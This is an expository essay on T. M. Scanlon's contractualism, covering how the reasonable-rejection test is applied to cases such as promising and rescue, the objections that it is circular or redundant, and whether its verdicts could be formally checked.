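# Scanlon's test of what no one could reasonably reject, and whether it can be formally checked

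## What does the test say, and how is it applied to a case?

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon first published in 1982 and later expanded into a book, *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It starts from the idea that people should be able to justify their actions to those affected by them. On this view, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Cohen (2015), in *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism*, gives the examples of lying and stealing, which are wrong because people can reasonably reject principles that permit them.

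Scanlon calls his theory contractualism, although it involves no contract. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a manuscript he presented at New York University in October 2025, he writes that he somewhat regrets choosing the name. In his view, morality rests on facts about the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles, not on what they have agreed to or would agree to if they met.

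Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, confines the theory to what people owe to one another, which is only part of what people call moral. Neglecting one's own talents may be a moral fault, but the theory does not cover it. Derek Parfit, one of the theory's main critics, suspected that this restriction made the theory trivial, since a theory that covers only the part of morality it fits will of course fit that part. Scanlon replies that people have different reasons for caring about the different kinds of fault, so the boundary marks a real difference in subject matter. In the 2025 manuscript, he also limits the theory to how rational beings treat one another, because only they can have reasons to accept or reject a standard. He holds that cruelty to animals is still open to moral objection, but for reasons this theory does not supply.

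### The formula, part by part

In Scanlon's 1998 wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if any set of principles of a certain kind forbids it in the circumstances. These are principles for "the general regulation of behaviour" which nobody could reasonably reject as "a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". The wording in his 1982 essay, "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", is almost the same, but it has "system of rules" instead of "set of principles".

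By the time of the 1982 essay, according to Darwall's *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Scanlon had come to doubt that the concept of well-being could play the role given to it by consequentialist theories, which judge acts or rules by how good their outcomes are. He still considered how a principle affects people's important interests, but instead of asking how much good the effects add up to, he asked whether they give any one person grounds for rejecting the principle.

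In Scanlon's theory, a *principle* is a claim that certain considerations are, or are not, sufficient reason for anyone to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. For example, "Keep your promises" is shorthand for something like the principle that having assured someone you will do something is normally conclusive reason to do it. Scanlon compares principles to Immanuel Kant's maxims, but unlike a maxim, which belongs to one agent's action, a principle applies to everyone.

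*General regulation of behaviour* means that people at large accept the principle, act on it, and know that others do too. The test is about what life would be like under those conditions, not about one person's private policy.

The 1982 essay explains that an *informed* agreement cannot rest on superstition or on false beliefs about the consequences of actions, even if the person could not have known better. An *unforced* agreement cannot result from coercion, or from the milder pressure of having to accept poor terms because the other side can hold out longer.

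Scanlon also stipulates an aim for everyone taking part, which is explicit in a second 1998 wording that Hieronymi quotes in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*. The people who judge whether to reject a principle are themselves looking for principles that others with the same motivation could not reasonably reject. Someone who rejected every principle that burdened him at all would not be taking part in the test. Only the imagined parties are assumed to have this aim. Many actual people have no interest in justifying themselves, and the 1982 essay is clear that the principles have to work in a world that includes them.

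Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, rather than whether everyone could reasonably accept it, because some people will accept almost anything. Suppose a principle imposes severe and avoidable hardship on a few very self-sacrificing people, who agree to bear it. Their agreement may be reasonable, but refusing would also have been reasonable, and for Scanlon that is enough to put the principle in doubt. In *Contractualism*, Suikkanen uses the same kind of person to explain why the theory cannot simply be about which justifications people do in fact accept. That would turn morality into a manageable empirical question, but it would also permit mistreating modest people.

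Under Scanlon's test, an act is wrong if and only if, for *every* principle that permits it, there is *at least one* standpoint from which a person has sufficient reason to reject that principle, taking the opposing reasons of others into account. A standpoint is a type of position that someone can occupy under a principle, such as the person who makes a promise or the person who receives one. Showing that an act is wrong therefore requires showing that every principle permitting it can be reasonably rejected, whereas one permissive principle that no one could reasonably reject is enough to defend it.

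In his 1982 essay, Scanlon expects many different sets of principles to pass the test, since there are many decent ways of, for example, organising care for the old. But where everyone needs some arrangement and a society has settled on an acceptable one, a principle that let individuals ignore it and choose whichever they preferred could itself reasonably be rejected. Scanlon calls this the Principle of Established Practices, and it makes the theory's verdicts depend partly on local convention.

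### The two questions the theory has to answer

Scanlon wants the formula to say what wrongness consists in, and so clarify what people are thinking about when they wonder whether something is wrong. He also wants it to explain why anyone should treat moral standards as authoritative. The 2025 manuscript calls the first the question of content and the second the question of acceptance. Hieronymi uses Scanlon's older names for them, subject matter and motivation.

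She illustrates the difficulty of the second by comparing morality with prudence. People floss their teeth to avoid gum disease, and if someone asks why prudent action in general matters, the answer is the person's own well-being. When the same question is asked about morality, people give very different answers, such as God's commands, the harmony of the soul, human dignity or the general happiness. Any answer also faces a dilemma that Scanlon names after H. A. Prichard, who argued in 1912 that moral philosophy rests on a mistake. Reasons outside morality, such as profit or reputation, don't address the question, but saying only that wrong acts are wrong explains nothing to someone who doubts that morality matters.

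Scanlon tries to avoid both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his phrase "mutual recognition" to describe the relation we have with others when we act on principles they could not reasonably reject, and people have good reason to want to live with others in that way. Someone who complains about how a principle treats her can be told that its justification takes her reasons as seriously as anyone else's. Accepting a principle covers both what a person must do and what that person may demand, so the question is as pressing for someone who needs help as for someone who has to give it.

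Nicholas Southwood, who defends a rival form of contractualism, has objected that this does not go deep enough. Scanlon answers that he cannot see how to go deeper, and describes claims about reasons as "the bedrock (or perhaps I should say the shifting sand)" of the view. Anyone trying to verify a contractualist verdict will therefore eventually reach claims that some consideration is a sufficient reason for something, and the theory has nothing more basic to support those claims.

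### Rawls, Gauthier, Gaus and the utilitarians

Several better-known theories also invoke justification to everyone, and it is easy to read Scanlon as a variant of one of them.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Each chooses out of self-interest but has to take everyone into account, since any of them might end up in any position. Scanlon's parties know who they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they take others into account because they want to justify themselves. Rawls also wanted principles for political institutions, while Scanlon wants principles for conduct.

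David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, treats moral rules as the terms of cooperation that self-interested people would find mutually advantageous. In such a theory, people want to justify themselves to others in order to gain their cooperation, and would have no reason to justify themselves to anyone who had nothing to offer.

Scanlon contrasts his view most fully with that of Gerald Gaus, a theorist of public justification. For Gaus, a rule governing some area of life is justified only if every citizen has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no rule there. Citizens judge this by their own standards, including their moral convictions, provided that others can make sense of them. A rule requiring help for people in need therefore fails if even one citizen thinks the needy undeserving and so has no reason to prefer it. Scanlon asks what has become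 of respect for the people whose need that citizen dismisses. He calls his own test "interactive". Whether my reason for rejecting a principle is sufficient depends on your reasons for wanting the protection it gives, whether or not I care about you.

Scanlon grants that the choice between the two kinds of justification is itself a moral view in a broad sense, a view about how people have reason to live together, so he does not claim to settle it on neutral ground. The interactive test tends to support very heavy duties of aid, because a person in desperate need nearly always has a stronger objection than a comfortable person who would rather not help. Elizabeth Ashford has argued that it leads to an exceedingly demanding principle, and Scanlon treats this as an open problem. Gaus and Gauthier avoid the problem by having morality require less.

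Utilitarians, finally, judge acts or rules by the total well-being they produce. Like contractualists, they believe that everyone's life matters equally and that moral verdicts depend on how people's lives go. But a utilitarian counts my headache in the total whatever burdens other people bear, while for Scanlon it gives me a reason to object, which I can reconsider in light of other people's reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a reasonable person may withdraw an objection on seeing that someone else would fare much worse under every alternative, but it makes no sense to speak of withdrawing one's pain. Whether the number of people on each side should matter is a harder question, on which Scanlon has changed his position.

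### Running the test

Scanlon describes a way of thinking rather than an algorithm, but it has an order, which Suikkanen reconstructs from Scanlon's 1998 book. His running example is an unnamed act, which could be a practical joke played on a colleague. The act mildly amuses the person who does it and does the victim trivial harm on any one occasion, but it seriously harms someone who suffers it repeatedly.

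The test starts with a candidate principle, here one that permits the joke. A principle includes some understanding of when it applies, which exceptions it allows and how strong it is when it conflicts with something else, so Suikkanen warns against picturing principles as bare commands of the form "always" or "never".

The next step is to list the standpoints. In the simplest case there are two, the joker and the target. These are roles rather than particular people, and one person may occupy both in the same week. Writers define standpoints slightly differently. In Suikkanen's account, a standpoint is the life a person would lead under the principle. On Rahul Kumar's reading, which *Navigating Nonidentity* discusses, it is a type of person from whose perspective someone can reject the principle. Kumar's reading helps with future people, since we can ask what anyone in their position could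 object to without knowing who will exist.

The next step is to collect the reasons that people in each standpoint have for objecting. Scanlon requires these reasons to be *personal*, meaning that people have them because of how living under the principle would affect their own lives. In *Saving Scanlon*, Ridge (2001) says that grounds for rejection must be agent-relative, meaning that they refer back to the person who has them. "This would injure me" therefore qualifies, but "This would lower the total of human happiness" does not. People also cannot pool their objections, so ten colleagues who each find the joke slightly tiresome have ten slight objections rather than one large one.

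A reason must also be *generic*, meaning that anyone in the standpoint would have it, whatever their particular tastes and projects. Clear examples are the reasons people have to avoid bodily harm, to keep control over their own bodies, and to be able to rely on what others tell them. The fact that a particular target secretly enjoys the attention does not count.

*Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) concentrates on a problem with this second restriction. The generic reason that supports a principle applies in only some of the cases the principle covers, so the principle seems to cover too much. For example, a rule against reading other people's letters covers the letter of a man who would not mind, and it is unclear what is wrong with reading his. Scanlon's 2025 account of privacy suggests a reply. People need some shared norm to mark out what others may not look at, and once a reasonable norm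 exists, breaking it is wrong even when nothing else bad comes of it. This reply may only move the puzzle, since one can still ask why the norm should cover the man who does not mind.

Within these limits, a wide range of reasons is admissible, including some that don't concern well-being. For example, one principle might distribute benefits and burdens by race, while another distributes the same benefits and burdens at random. Someone who loses under the first is no worse off than someone who loses under the second, but he has a further objection because the first principle burdens him in a way that fails to respect his status as a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a legitimate ground for rejection. However, he may not object that the principle would let others wrong him, because the test is supposed to explain wrongness and would be circular if it presupposed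 it. Whether the word "reasonable" already presupposes wrongness is a separate question.

It is hard to judge an objection to a principle without knowing what would replace it, so the next step is to name the alternatives and collect the objections to them too. If every alternative to a burdensome principle burdens someone else far more, the first objection looks weak. For the joke, the obvious alternative is a principle that forbids it, and the only objection to that principle comes from people who would lose a moment's amusement. As Suikkanen points out, we hold other principles fixed while weighing one, because what people already owe one another affects how much a new principle would burden them. We can examine those other principles in turn, but never all at once.

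The remaining step is to judge whether each objection is *sufficient* reason to reject the principle, given the reasons on the other side. Suikkanen's reconstruction compares the strongest personal objection to each principle with the strongest personal objection to its rivals, and the strongest objection to the forbidding principle turns out to be much weaker. In the 2025 manuscript, Scanlon gives up the idea that only the strongest opposing reason counts, but he still asks whether a reason is sufficient. The theory needs only yes-or-no answers to questions of the type "Is this reason sufficient for rejecting the principle, given those opposing reasons?", not a scale that assigns every reason a number. He also allows that some of these questions may have no determinate answer, in which case some moral questions have none either.

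### Why principles and not single acts

The joke shows one reason why Scanlon tests principles rather than single acts. The target has almost nothing to complain of on a single occasion, but has a serious objection to living under a principle that permits the joke whenever anyone feels like it. Parfit's examples are acts of pollution that each cost other people less than ten cents, or shorten their lives by less than a minute. When many people act in such ways, the losses add up for each victim. Counting one victim's losses together does not break the rule against pooling different people's objections.

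Burdens on the agent can also add up. A passer-by gives up very little by pulling one drowning child out of a pond. But Scanlon imagines someone who lives near a pond where children often play unsupervised, and who walks past it all the time. A duty to rescue could take over a good part of that person's life. This burden may still not be heavy enough to defeat the duty, but it is a reason against a principle that lets everybody else do nothing about a fence or a lifeguard. The example also shows that the list of alternatives should include more than "rescue" and "do not rescue".

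The other main reason is assurance. People want strangers to stay out of their homes, and they also want to be able to count on it. Counting actual intrusions doesn't measure the value of that confidence, which comes from knowing that others accept a principle that rules intrusion out. John Stuart Mill called this good "security" and criticized Jeremy Bentham for overlooking it by judging acts by their specific consequences. Scanlon agrees with Mill, and these general effects are his main reason for preferring a contractualism that judges principles to the version Hannoch Scheinman has defended, which judges acts one by one.

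Scanlon now thinks he used to conflate some of these cases. A person's reason to object to being hit does not depend on whether others accept a principle against hitting. Most cases of accumulated small harm are different. One person's emissions, for example, make no noticeable difference, and they are wrong because they violate a norm that people have established to prevent the harm. Where no such norm exists yet, he thinks people have to do something toward establishing one, not just quietly behave as if it existed.

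### A promise and a person in need

Promising is the case Scanlon works through most carefully in the manuscript, and it shows what the procedure can and cannot settle. Suppose Ann has told Ben she will help him move house on Saturday. On her way there, she meets a stranger who needs help that would take up the day.

Scanlon's basic principle of fidelity applies when one person has assured another that she will do something that is, as far as she can tell, permissible. She must also have good reason to believe that he wants the assurance and may rely on it. Unless he releases her, her assurance is then normally a conclusive reason to do what she said. To apply the test, we ask what objections the promisor, the promisee, and the third party in need could each raise against the possible principles.

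The first principle to consider lets promisors back out whenever they like. Promisees have a strong objection because they have reason to want assurances they can rely on. Promisors have a similar objection because they cannot offer a useful assurance under this principle. Being bound by a promise is a burden, but people can avoid it by not promising, so it does not outweigh these objections, and the principle can reasonably be rejected.

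A principle with no exceptions fails for the opposite reason. It would require someone to keep an appointment even when a third party was in grave need and no one else could help. The person in need could reasonably reject that principle.

Comparing benefits would not repair this. Suppose a promise gave way whenever breaking it would help the third party more than keeping it would help the promisee. This looks sensible, even humane, for any single Saturday, but as a general principle it would make promises meaningless. Somebody could nearly always make better use of the promisor's time, so Ben would have no assurance of anything. Scanlon concludes that people's reasons for wanting to give and receive assurances are sufficient to reject this principle as well.

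The version that survives lies between the last two. Under it, a promise binds unless breaking it is the only way to help someone in serious need. Scanlon does not think anyone can say exactly, in the abstract, how serious the need must be. He therefore calls the principle a schema, a term he takes from R. Jay Wallace. It fixes the kind of case, the parties and the considerations that count, but leaves open when an opposing reason is strong enough to justify an exception.

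The judgment that fills the gap is still constrained. Ann may not just weigh the stranger's need against Ben's inconvenience, because that would bring back the rejected benefit-comparing principle one case at a time. She has to ask how well people in general could rely on promises if needs of this kind always released the promisor. Scanlon thinks the same question explains why deathbed promises are hard. Someone promises a dying man to do something, and later finds that the effort could do much more good elsewhere. It may be unclear whether people's wish to be able to make promises that hold even then is a sufficient reason to reject an exception, and he takes that to be why the cases trouble us.

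The twentieth-century British intuitionist W. D. Ross would have described Ann's predicament as a clash of two "prima facie" duties, fidelity and benevolence, and left her to judge which was weightier. Scanlon acknowledges that his schema resembles a prima facie duty, but he claims to improve on Ross by saying what the judgment is about, namely whether certain reasons suffice for or against a particular exception. He anticipates the objection that he has only redescribed what everybody already believes about promises, and replies that he has explained *why* we should believe it. That seems fair for the two extreme principles and the benefit-comparing one, where the argument identifies who would object and why. The explanation is weaker at the threshold of "serious need", where two careful people could agree on every standpoint and every reason in the case and still disagree about whether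 Ann should turn back.

### Two ways of checking a verdict

A verdict reached this way can go wrong in two places. It helps to give the check on each its own name, though the names are not Scanlon's.

A *derivation check* asks whether the verdict follows from stated inputs by a stated rule. In the promise case, the inputs are a list of principles, the three standpoints, the reasons people have in each, and a yes or no for every question of sufficiency. The rule is the quantified test, under which the act is wrong if every principle that permits it has received at least one "yes, sufficient to reject". Once this is written down, people can check it line by line even if they disagree about ethics. The check is easier because the theory requires only yes-or-no answers, rather than a weight for every reason.

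An *input check* determines whether the standpoints, reasons and sufficiency judgments are complete and correct. Someone may have left out a standpoint, such as that of the people who would have to rely on Ann's word next month. A reason listed as generic may reflect one person's tastes, or a "yes" may be false. The list of principles needs the same scrutiny because the test covers every principle that permits the act. If the list omits the one defensible exception, permissible acts will be judged wrong.

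Suppose the stranger on Ann's route is a child drowning in a pond, and someone records a "yes" beside the claim that promisees have sufficient reason to reject any principle with an exception for saving lives. It then follows that Ann acts wrongly if she stops to help, and the argument passes the derivation check. The only mistake is that "yes", and finding it requires a judgment about what Ben could reasonably ask of Ann when a child is drowning.

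## What makes a rejection reasonable, and is the test circular?

The verdict on Ann and the drowning child depended on whether it would be reasonable for Ben to hold her to her promise. If "reasonable" means "morally acceptable", the test is circular. We would have to determine whether an act is wrong by working out whether people could reasonably reject the principles permitting it, but we could not work that out without already knowing what people may morally demand of one another.

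It is natural to suspect circularity, because in everyday speech "unreasonable" is often a reproach. Darwall discusses an example from Scanlon's 1998 book in which people negotiate over water rights with a rich landowner. He controls the talks, believes he is entitled to everything he owns, and dislikes having this questioned. The others would not be unreasonable to claim a minimum supply of water for everyone, but doing so might be irrational, since it could enrage him and leave everybody worse off. Being reasonable therefore differs from being prudent, but it is hard to define "reasonable" without mentioning fairness.

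### The convinced utilitarian

Darwall presses the point by imagining a utilitarian in the style of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thinks it self-evident that reason tells us to seek as much pleasure as possible for everyone taken together. Suppose a woman rejects the principle of utility because it may require her to bear heavy burdens that others escape. The utilitarian says her rejection is unreasonable, because her burdens bring a net gain. If the only reply is that nobody should have to bear so much for the sake of greater total pleasure, the test relies on the anti-utilitarian conclusion it was supposed to support.

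In 1982 Scanlon answered by doubting that there are moral properties whose authority is independent of any ideal agreement. He borrowed the doubt from J. L. Mackie, who had asked how "to-be-doneness" could be a feature of the world. Darwall does not think this helps, because the doubt neither rules out a utilitarian reading of reasonable agreement nor identifies a different one. A utilitarian could share the doubt, treat moral judgments as expressions of attitudes, and still call the woman unreasonable.

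Darwall's own answer starts from what it means to justify oneself *to* somebody. If a friend planning a holiday asks where you went last year, you can explain why you were glad you went camping. You have then given reasons for your choice, but you have not justified it to your friend, who had no claim to a justification. Justifying yourself to someone means recognising her standing to demand a justification, and Darwall takes the root idea of contractualism to be that everyone has this standing equally. Grounds for rejecting a principle must therefore be able to support claims that people make on each other. If something would increase pleasure, it is desirable from a benevolent point of view, but it does not follow that anyone can claim it. The utilitarian needs a further argument linking pleasure to legitimate claims before he can call the woman unreasonable.

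This shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the utilitarian, who may try to supply the argument. Darwall notes that some people defend utilitarianism as a matter of fairness. His answer also bases the theory on an equal authority to make claims, which already looks like a moral idea.

### Where the moral content comes from

In the 2025 manuscript, Scanlon argues that the word "reasonable" has no moral content of its own. An action is reasonable for a person if she has sufficient reason to do it, given the considerations that the context specifies. For example, it is not a moral criticism to call someone unreasonable for refusing to believe what the available evidence clearly supports. When we call a man unreasonable for ignoring other people's interests, the criticism is moral, but only because we assume that he ought to consider those interests and give them a certain importance.

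He then applies this to the contractualist formula, where the range includes only personal reasons and similar reasons of different people must count as equally important. Scanlon accepts that it is plausible to call these requirements moral. The restricted range gives him an answer to Darwall's utilitarian that does not depend on Mackie. Total pleasure is nobody's personal reason, so it falls outside the range, and the utilitarian actually disagrees with the choice of range.

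He argues that whether this makes the theory viciously circular depends on the theory's aim. An ordinary moral argument about whether an act is wrong may mention rights and duties, and it is circular only if it assumes the answer to the question it is meant to settle. But contractualism also aims to explain why moral standards have authority (the question of acceptance). Suppose someone argued that nobody could reasonably reject a principle letting people keep their organs, because people have a right to their organs. That argument would defeat this aim, since a person who needs an organ is asking why he should care about such a right.

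Scanlon thinks the test can count like reasons alike without being circular. He claims only that it is appealing to live with others on terms that take everyone's reasons equally seriously, not that anyone is morally entitled to such treatment. Darwall had already objected to this kind of answer. He argued that the appeal of treating one another as equals with authority to make demands shows at most that doing so would be desirable, not that anyone has that authority. Darwall can explain why others may hold a person to account, but the equal authority he relies on comes close to the entitlement that Scanlon wants to avoid presupposing. Scanlon avoids presupposing it, but has less to say to someone who finds those terms unattractive.

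Moral content could also enter through the way people describe their reasons. A person might object to a principle because it permits cruelty, and "cruel" is a moral word. Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, proposes that only the descriptive part of such a term should count in the test. Cruel acts cause severe physical or psychological damage, and this damage gives the victim a reason to reject principles permitting them. The proposal works well for cruelty but less well for unfairness, where Suikkanen suggests that the victim can object both to the loss and to being treated by different standards from others. People are often treated by different standards because of age, need or qualification, and a purely descriptive account does not show which differences are objectionable.

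Scanlon makes a larger concession about which reasons count. Whether an interest is relevant to a decision is, he writes, "broadly speaking a moral question", because it depends on what the decision is and how the parties are related, as well as on how much is at stake. For example, a neighbour may care passionately about whom Ann marries, yet she may have no obligation to consider his disappointment at all when she decides. Scanlon reaches this view of relevance through a case about interrupting a broadcast to relieve someone's pain. He sees no circularity as long as contractualism can itself determine which interests are relevant. He believes it can in the broadcast case, but allows that it may not be able to in general. He also accepts that the theory has less explanatory power because relevance is a moral question.

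So the reply answers the charge of circularity better for the word "reasonable" than for the test's inputs. A contractualist verdict need not assume what it sets out to prove, but it can depend on earlier moral judgments about whose interests count. Those judgments are hard to detect in a written argument because reasons dismissed as irrelevant do not appear in it. Anyone checking the inputs therefore has to look for omitted reasons as well as examine the listed ones.

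### Does reasonable rejection add anything?

Even if Scanlon's test is not circular, it may be redundant. In 1990 Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the example of torturing babies for fun. This is plainly wrong because of what it does to the babies, and anyone would reject a principle permitting it for the same reason, so it is unclear why we need to ask which principles people would reject. Suikkanen counts seventeen philosophers who made some version of this redundancy objection after Scanlon's 1998 book appeared.

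McNaughton and Rawling (2003), in *Can Scanlon avoid redundancy by passing the buck?*, state the redundancy objection as a dilemma. Suppose an act is wrong because it is forbidden by a principle that no one could reasonably reject. If the principle is basic, the act is wrong because that principle forbids it. If further reasons support the principle, the act is wrong for those reasons. Either way, we can explain why the act is wrong without mentioning that no one could reasonably reject the principle.

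Ridge replies that the critics overlook the requirement that grounds for rejection be agent-relative. The victim's ground for rejecting a principle that permits torture is that she would suffer. The torturer cannot have that reason, because nobody is going to torture him, so its bearing on what he should do needs an explanation. In Suikkanen's reconstruction of Ridge's argument, her reason bears on what he should do because he has reason to want to be able to justify his conduct to her.

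A critic can respond that everyone has some reason to reduce suffering, whoever suffers, and that the torturer can act on it simply by stopping. Suikkanen replies that this impartial reason seems surprisingly weak, citing Joshua Gert's observation that it is rational to give money to a charity that reduces torture but at least as rational to see a film instead. Yet the torturer is causing the pain, not merely failing to prevent it, and the critic may believe there is a strong and direct reason against causing pain. Ridge shows a gap between the victim's reason and the torturer's, but not that only contractualism can close it. Wang (2025), in *Why Is Contractual Procedure of T. M. Scanlon Not Redundant?*, makes the related complaint that Ridge's distinction makes it difficult to connect grounds for rejection with moral reasons at all.

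In *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy*, Philip Stratton-Lake describes the objection that if a principle is rejectable because it permits acts with some feature, those acts are wrong simply because they have that feature. To escape this objection, he suggests treating wrongness in a similar way to Scanlon's "buck-passing" account of goodness, in which calling a thing good only reports that there are reasons to favour it and does not add another. The cruelty of torture is then the reason not to do it, and the contractualist formula states what it is for the act to be wrong, without adding a further reason.

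McNaughton and Rawling reply that this only moves the redundancy. If wrongness adds no reason, then "there is sufficient reason not to reject principles forbidding this act" becomes a long-winded way of saying "there is sufficient reason not to do it". The defence also contradicts Scanlon's 1998 book, where he holds that the wrongness of an act is itself a reason, and normally a sufficient one, not to do it. Wang rejects the defence on similar grounds and argues that the contractualist principle is an independent source of reasons, rooted in people's rational agency. Wang's view is hard to reconcile with the 2025 manuscript, where Scanlon says he finds Kant's attempt to ground morality in rational agency unconvincing.

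In their reply, McNaughton and Rawling assume that the reasons for accepting a prohibition are always the same as the reasons against the particular act. Suikkanen's best argument is that they can differ. A drunk driver may get home without hurting anyone, but people still have strong reason to reject a principle that permits drunk driving, because of the injuries it would lead to. Suikkanen says the same about an attempted murder that fails.

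Scanlon's own cases of norms serve the argument better than the drunk driver, since the risk was already a reason not to drive that night. There is almost no objection to one person's emissions alone, yet everyone has strong reason to want a norm limiting emissions. In such a case, an account of which principles people could reject explains why the act is wrong, while features of the act alone do not. The account adds much less in the case of torture, and Thomson's torture example seems powerful because it is so one-sided.

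Paletta (2014), in *The Structural Competence of Contractualism*, shows why the objections on both sides matter. When a man sleeps with his best friend's fiancée, the disloyalty and the pain seem enough to explain why this is wrong. But suppose a person can prevent a terrorist attack only by betraying a friend. The disloyalty and the pain are the same, but the betrayal may be permissible, because the victims of the attack would have a stronger objection to a principle forbidding it. Whether a betrayal is wrong therefore depends on how the objections compare, not only on its bad features.

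The critic can now ask what decides which objection is strongest. Tamra Frei, whose objection Paletta discusses, argues that if some impartial principle decides this, that principle alone determines the verdict. Philip Pettit suspects that acceptable principles have something in common, such as securing a certain level of happiness for the worst off, and that contractualism is merely a way of detecting it. Paletta replies that no single standard decides every case. It may be reasonable to reject a principle that lets a judge favour her family in court, but not to reject the same principle when she is at home, because different interests are at stake. That is a good answer to Pettit, whose objection requires one standard behind all the verdicts. It doesn't remove the worry that people compare objections by consulting the moral convictions they already had, since those can vary with the circumstances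 too.

Suikkanen tries to meet this worry by distinguishing people's intuitions about right and wrong from their intuitions about what they have reason to avoid in their own lives. Contractualism uses the second kind to test the first. He adds that we can criticise the second kind without appealing to morality. People can be misinformed about what life under a principle would be like. For example, a demanding duty to help others sounds intolerably intrusive if we imagine constant personal interruptions, but much of the help could come through taxes and fire departments. People can also be inconsistent, as when someone dismisses another person's objection on grounds that would equally dismiss his own. Two people who disagree about ethics could both use these checks on the test's inputs. The checks don't guarantee a single answer, because well-informed and consistent people may still disagree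 about whether a reason is sufficient.

In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, a talk from 2016, Parfit warned of another way the formula could be empty. If "wrong" just means "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", then the formula is a "concealed tautology" that everyone can accept, whatever they believe about ethics. Parfit recommended claiming instead that being disallowed by such a principle *makes* an act wrong in other senses, in that the act is unjustifiable to others, is blameworthy, and gives the agent reason for remorse. Scanlon had moved in this direction in 2004, when he wrote that he should not have described contractualism as an account of the property of wrongness. The 2025 manuscript nevertheless refers again to "what it is to be right or wrong". Parfit's version is easier to defend against the charge of redundancy, because cruelty and deceit can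 make acts wrong while unjustifiability can be a more general feature that explains what such acts have in common.

### Sufficient reasons without weights

Scanlon thinks that when people compare two facts and say that one has more weight as a reason, they can only mean that it would be a sufficient reason for some choice in conditions where the other is a reason for an incompatible choice. Treating weight as something more than this counts reasons twice. The fact that the stove is hot is itself the reason not to touch it, and it doesn't supply a second thing, a reason with a certain weight. "Weight" is shorthand for a set of judgments about sufficiency, so nobody can find the weights first and derive the judgments from them.

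Even when a burden can be measured, deciding how strong a reason it gives someone takes a normative judgment. People have more reason to avoid five hours of pain than five minutes of the same pain, but the strength of the reason need not depend on the amount alone. Parfit argued that a given amount of relief matters more when the person would otherwise be worse off, and Scanlon is inclined to agree.

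The basic input to his test is therefore a yes-or-no judgment about whether reason R suffices for rejecting the principle, given the opposing reasons O1, …, On. A utilitarian who adds up happiness must compare how much better one person's life would be with how much worse another's would be. Scanlon says contractualism needs only a partial ordering, a ranking that may leave some pairs of reasons, or of sets of reasons, unranked.

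Replacing a partial ordering with numbers adds information that nobody supplied. Suppose we judge that avoiding twelve months of pain is a stronger reason than avoiding eleven, but find no answer when we compare either with keeping a vocation. Any number we assign to keeping the vocation will rank it above both, below both, or between them. Even if we set it equal to one, it will still rank above or below the other.

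Adding the numbers together also assumes that each reason contributes in the same way wherever it occurs. Sidgwick thought of benefits like this, as forming a "mathematical whole", but Scanlon denies that reasons work this way. Suikkanen, drawing on Garrett Cullity's work, gives the example of someone planning a party when an accident happens nearby. The accident makes having fun inappropriate, so the fun people would have had stops counting as a reason for the party, rather than being outweighed. A model that adds up fixed weights cannot represent this without an extra rule for cancelling reasons.

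A modeller can still assign weights, but the weights are the modeller's own contribution, and a verdict that depends on them goes beyond Scanlon's theory. The verdict would be easier to defend if it stayed the same under every set of weights compatible with the yes-or-no judgments people had made.

Scanlon allows that it may sometimes be indeterminate whether a reason for rejecting a principle is sufficient. A formal record of these judgments therefore also needs a third entry, "no answer", besides "yes" and "no". If at least one principle permitting the act gets a clear "no" from every standpoint, meaning that nobody has sufficient reason to reject it, the act is permissible even if questions about other principles remain unsettled. If every permitting principle gets at least one clear "yes", the act is wrong. Otherwise the verdict is indeterminate.

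This differs from a case in which several rival sets of principles are all acceptable. Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, observes that Scanlon allows for such cases where people need some established practice and several would do, but finds no clear sign that he allows for them on more central moral issues. If a program reported "undecided" in both cases, its output would not distinguish having several acceptable principles from not knowing whether a principle is acceptable.

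The word "permits" also needs care. McNaughton and Rawling point out that if a principle permits whatever it does not forbid, a ban on gratuitous torture permits murder for hire. No one could reasonably reject that ban, so a principle permitting murder for hire passes the test, and murder for hire comes out as permissible. Saying instead that an act is wrong if *some* principle permitting it is rejectable would make telling the truth wrong, because people could reasonably reject a ban on gratuitous whistling, and that ban permits telling the truth. McNaughton and Rawling suggest that Scanlon probably means a principle that is rejectable *because* it permits the act, but a list of yes-or-no answers does not record that reason. The simpler repair is to keep Scanlon's definition of a principle as a claim about sufficient reasons. A ban on torture makes no such claim about murder for hire, so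 it does not permit murder for hire in the relevant sense.

### Grey's organ and White's extra years

Parfit's Case One challenges these sufficiency judgments. Grey could give one of his organs to White. He would lose a few years of life, and White would gain many more. Most people would admire Grey for donating the organ but would not think he was obliged to.

Parfit argued that contractualism does oblige Grey to give up the organ. He appealed to what he called Scanlon's Greater Burden Claim, that you cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden other people much more. If Grey keeps the organ, White loses more than Grey would lose by giving it up. White could therefore reject any principle that allows Grey to keep it. The same argument would apply to money, property, time and energy, so people would always have to give up a benefit when someone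 else would gain significantly more from it than they would lose. Scanlon calls this the General Narrow Benefit Requirement. He calls it "narrow" because it takes into account only the consequences of the particular act.

In his reply, Scanlon argues that Parfit leaves out the effects of living under a principle. White needs a sufficient reason to want a *general* ability to demand organs from people who would benefit less from them. Anyone living under a principle that granted this ability might have to give an organ as well as receive one. The ability would also be worth less than it seems, because White could keep his new organ only until someone came along who would benefit from it even more. He therefore could not count on any particular number of extra years.

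Scanlon compares this with Kant's example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, with no intention of doing so. If everyone regarded such promises as permissible, nobody would lend money in return for them. Kant rules out the man's policy because it contradicts itself, whereas Scanlon treats the self-defeating effect as one more fact to consider when asking whether a reason is sufficient. Taking this effect into account, he judges that White's reason for rejecting the principle that lets people keep their organs is not sufficient, although he admits that others may dispute this.

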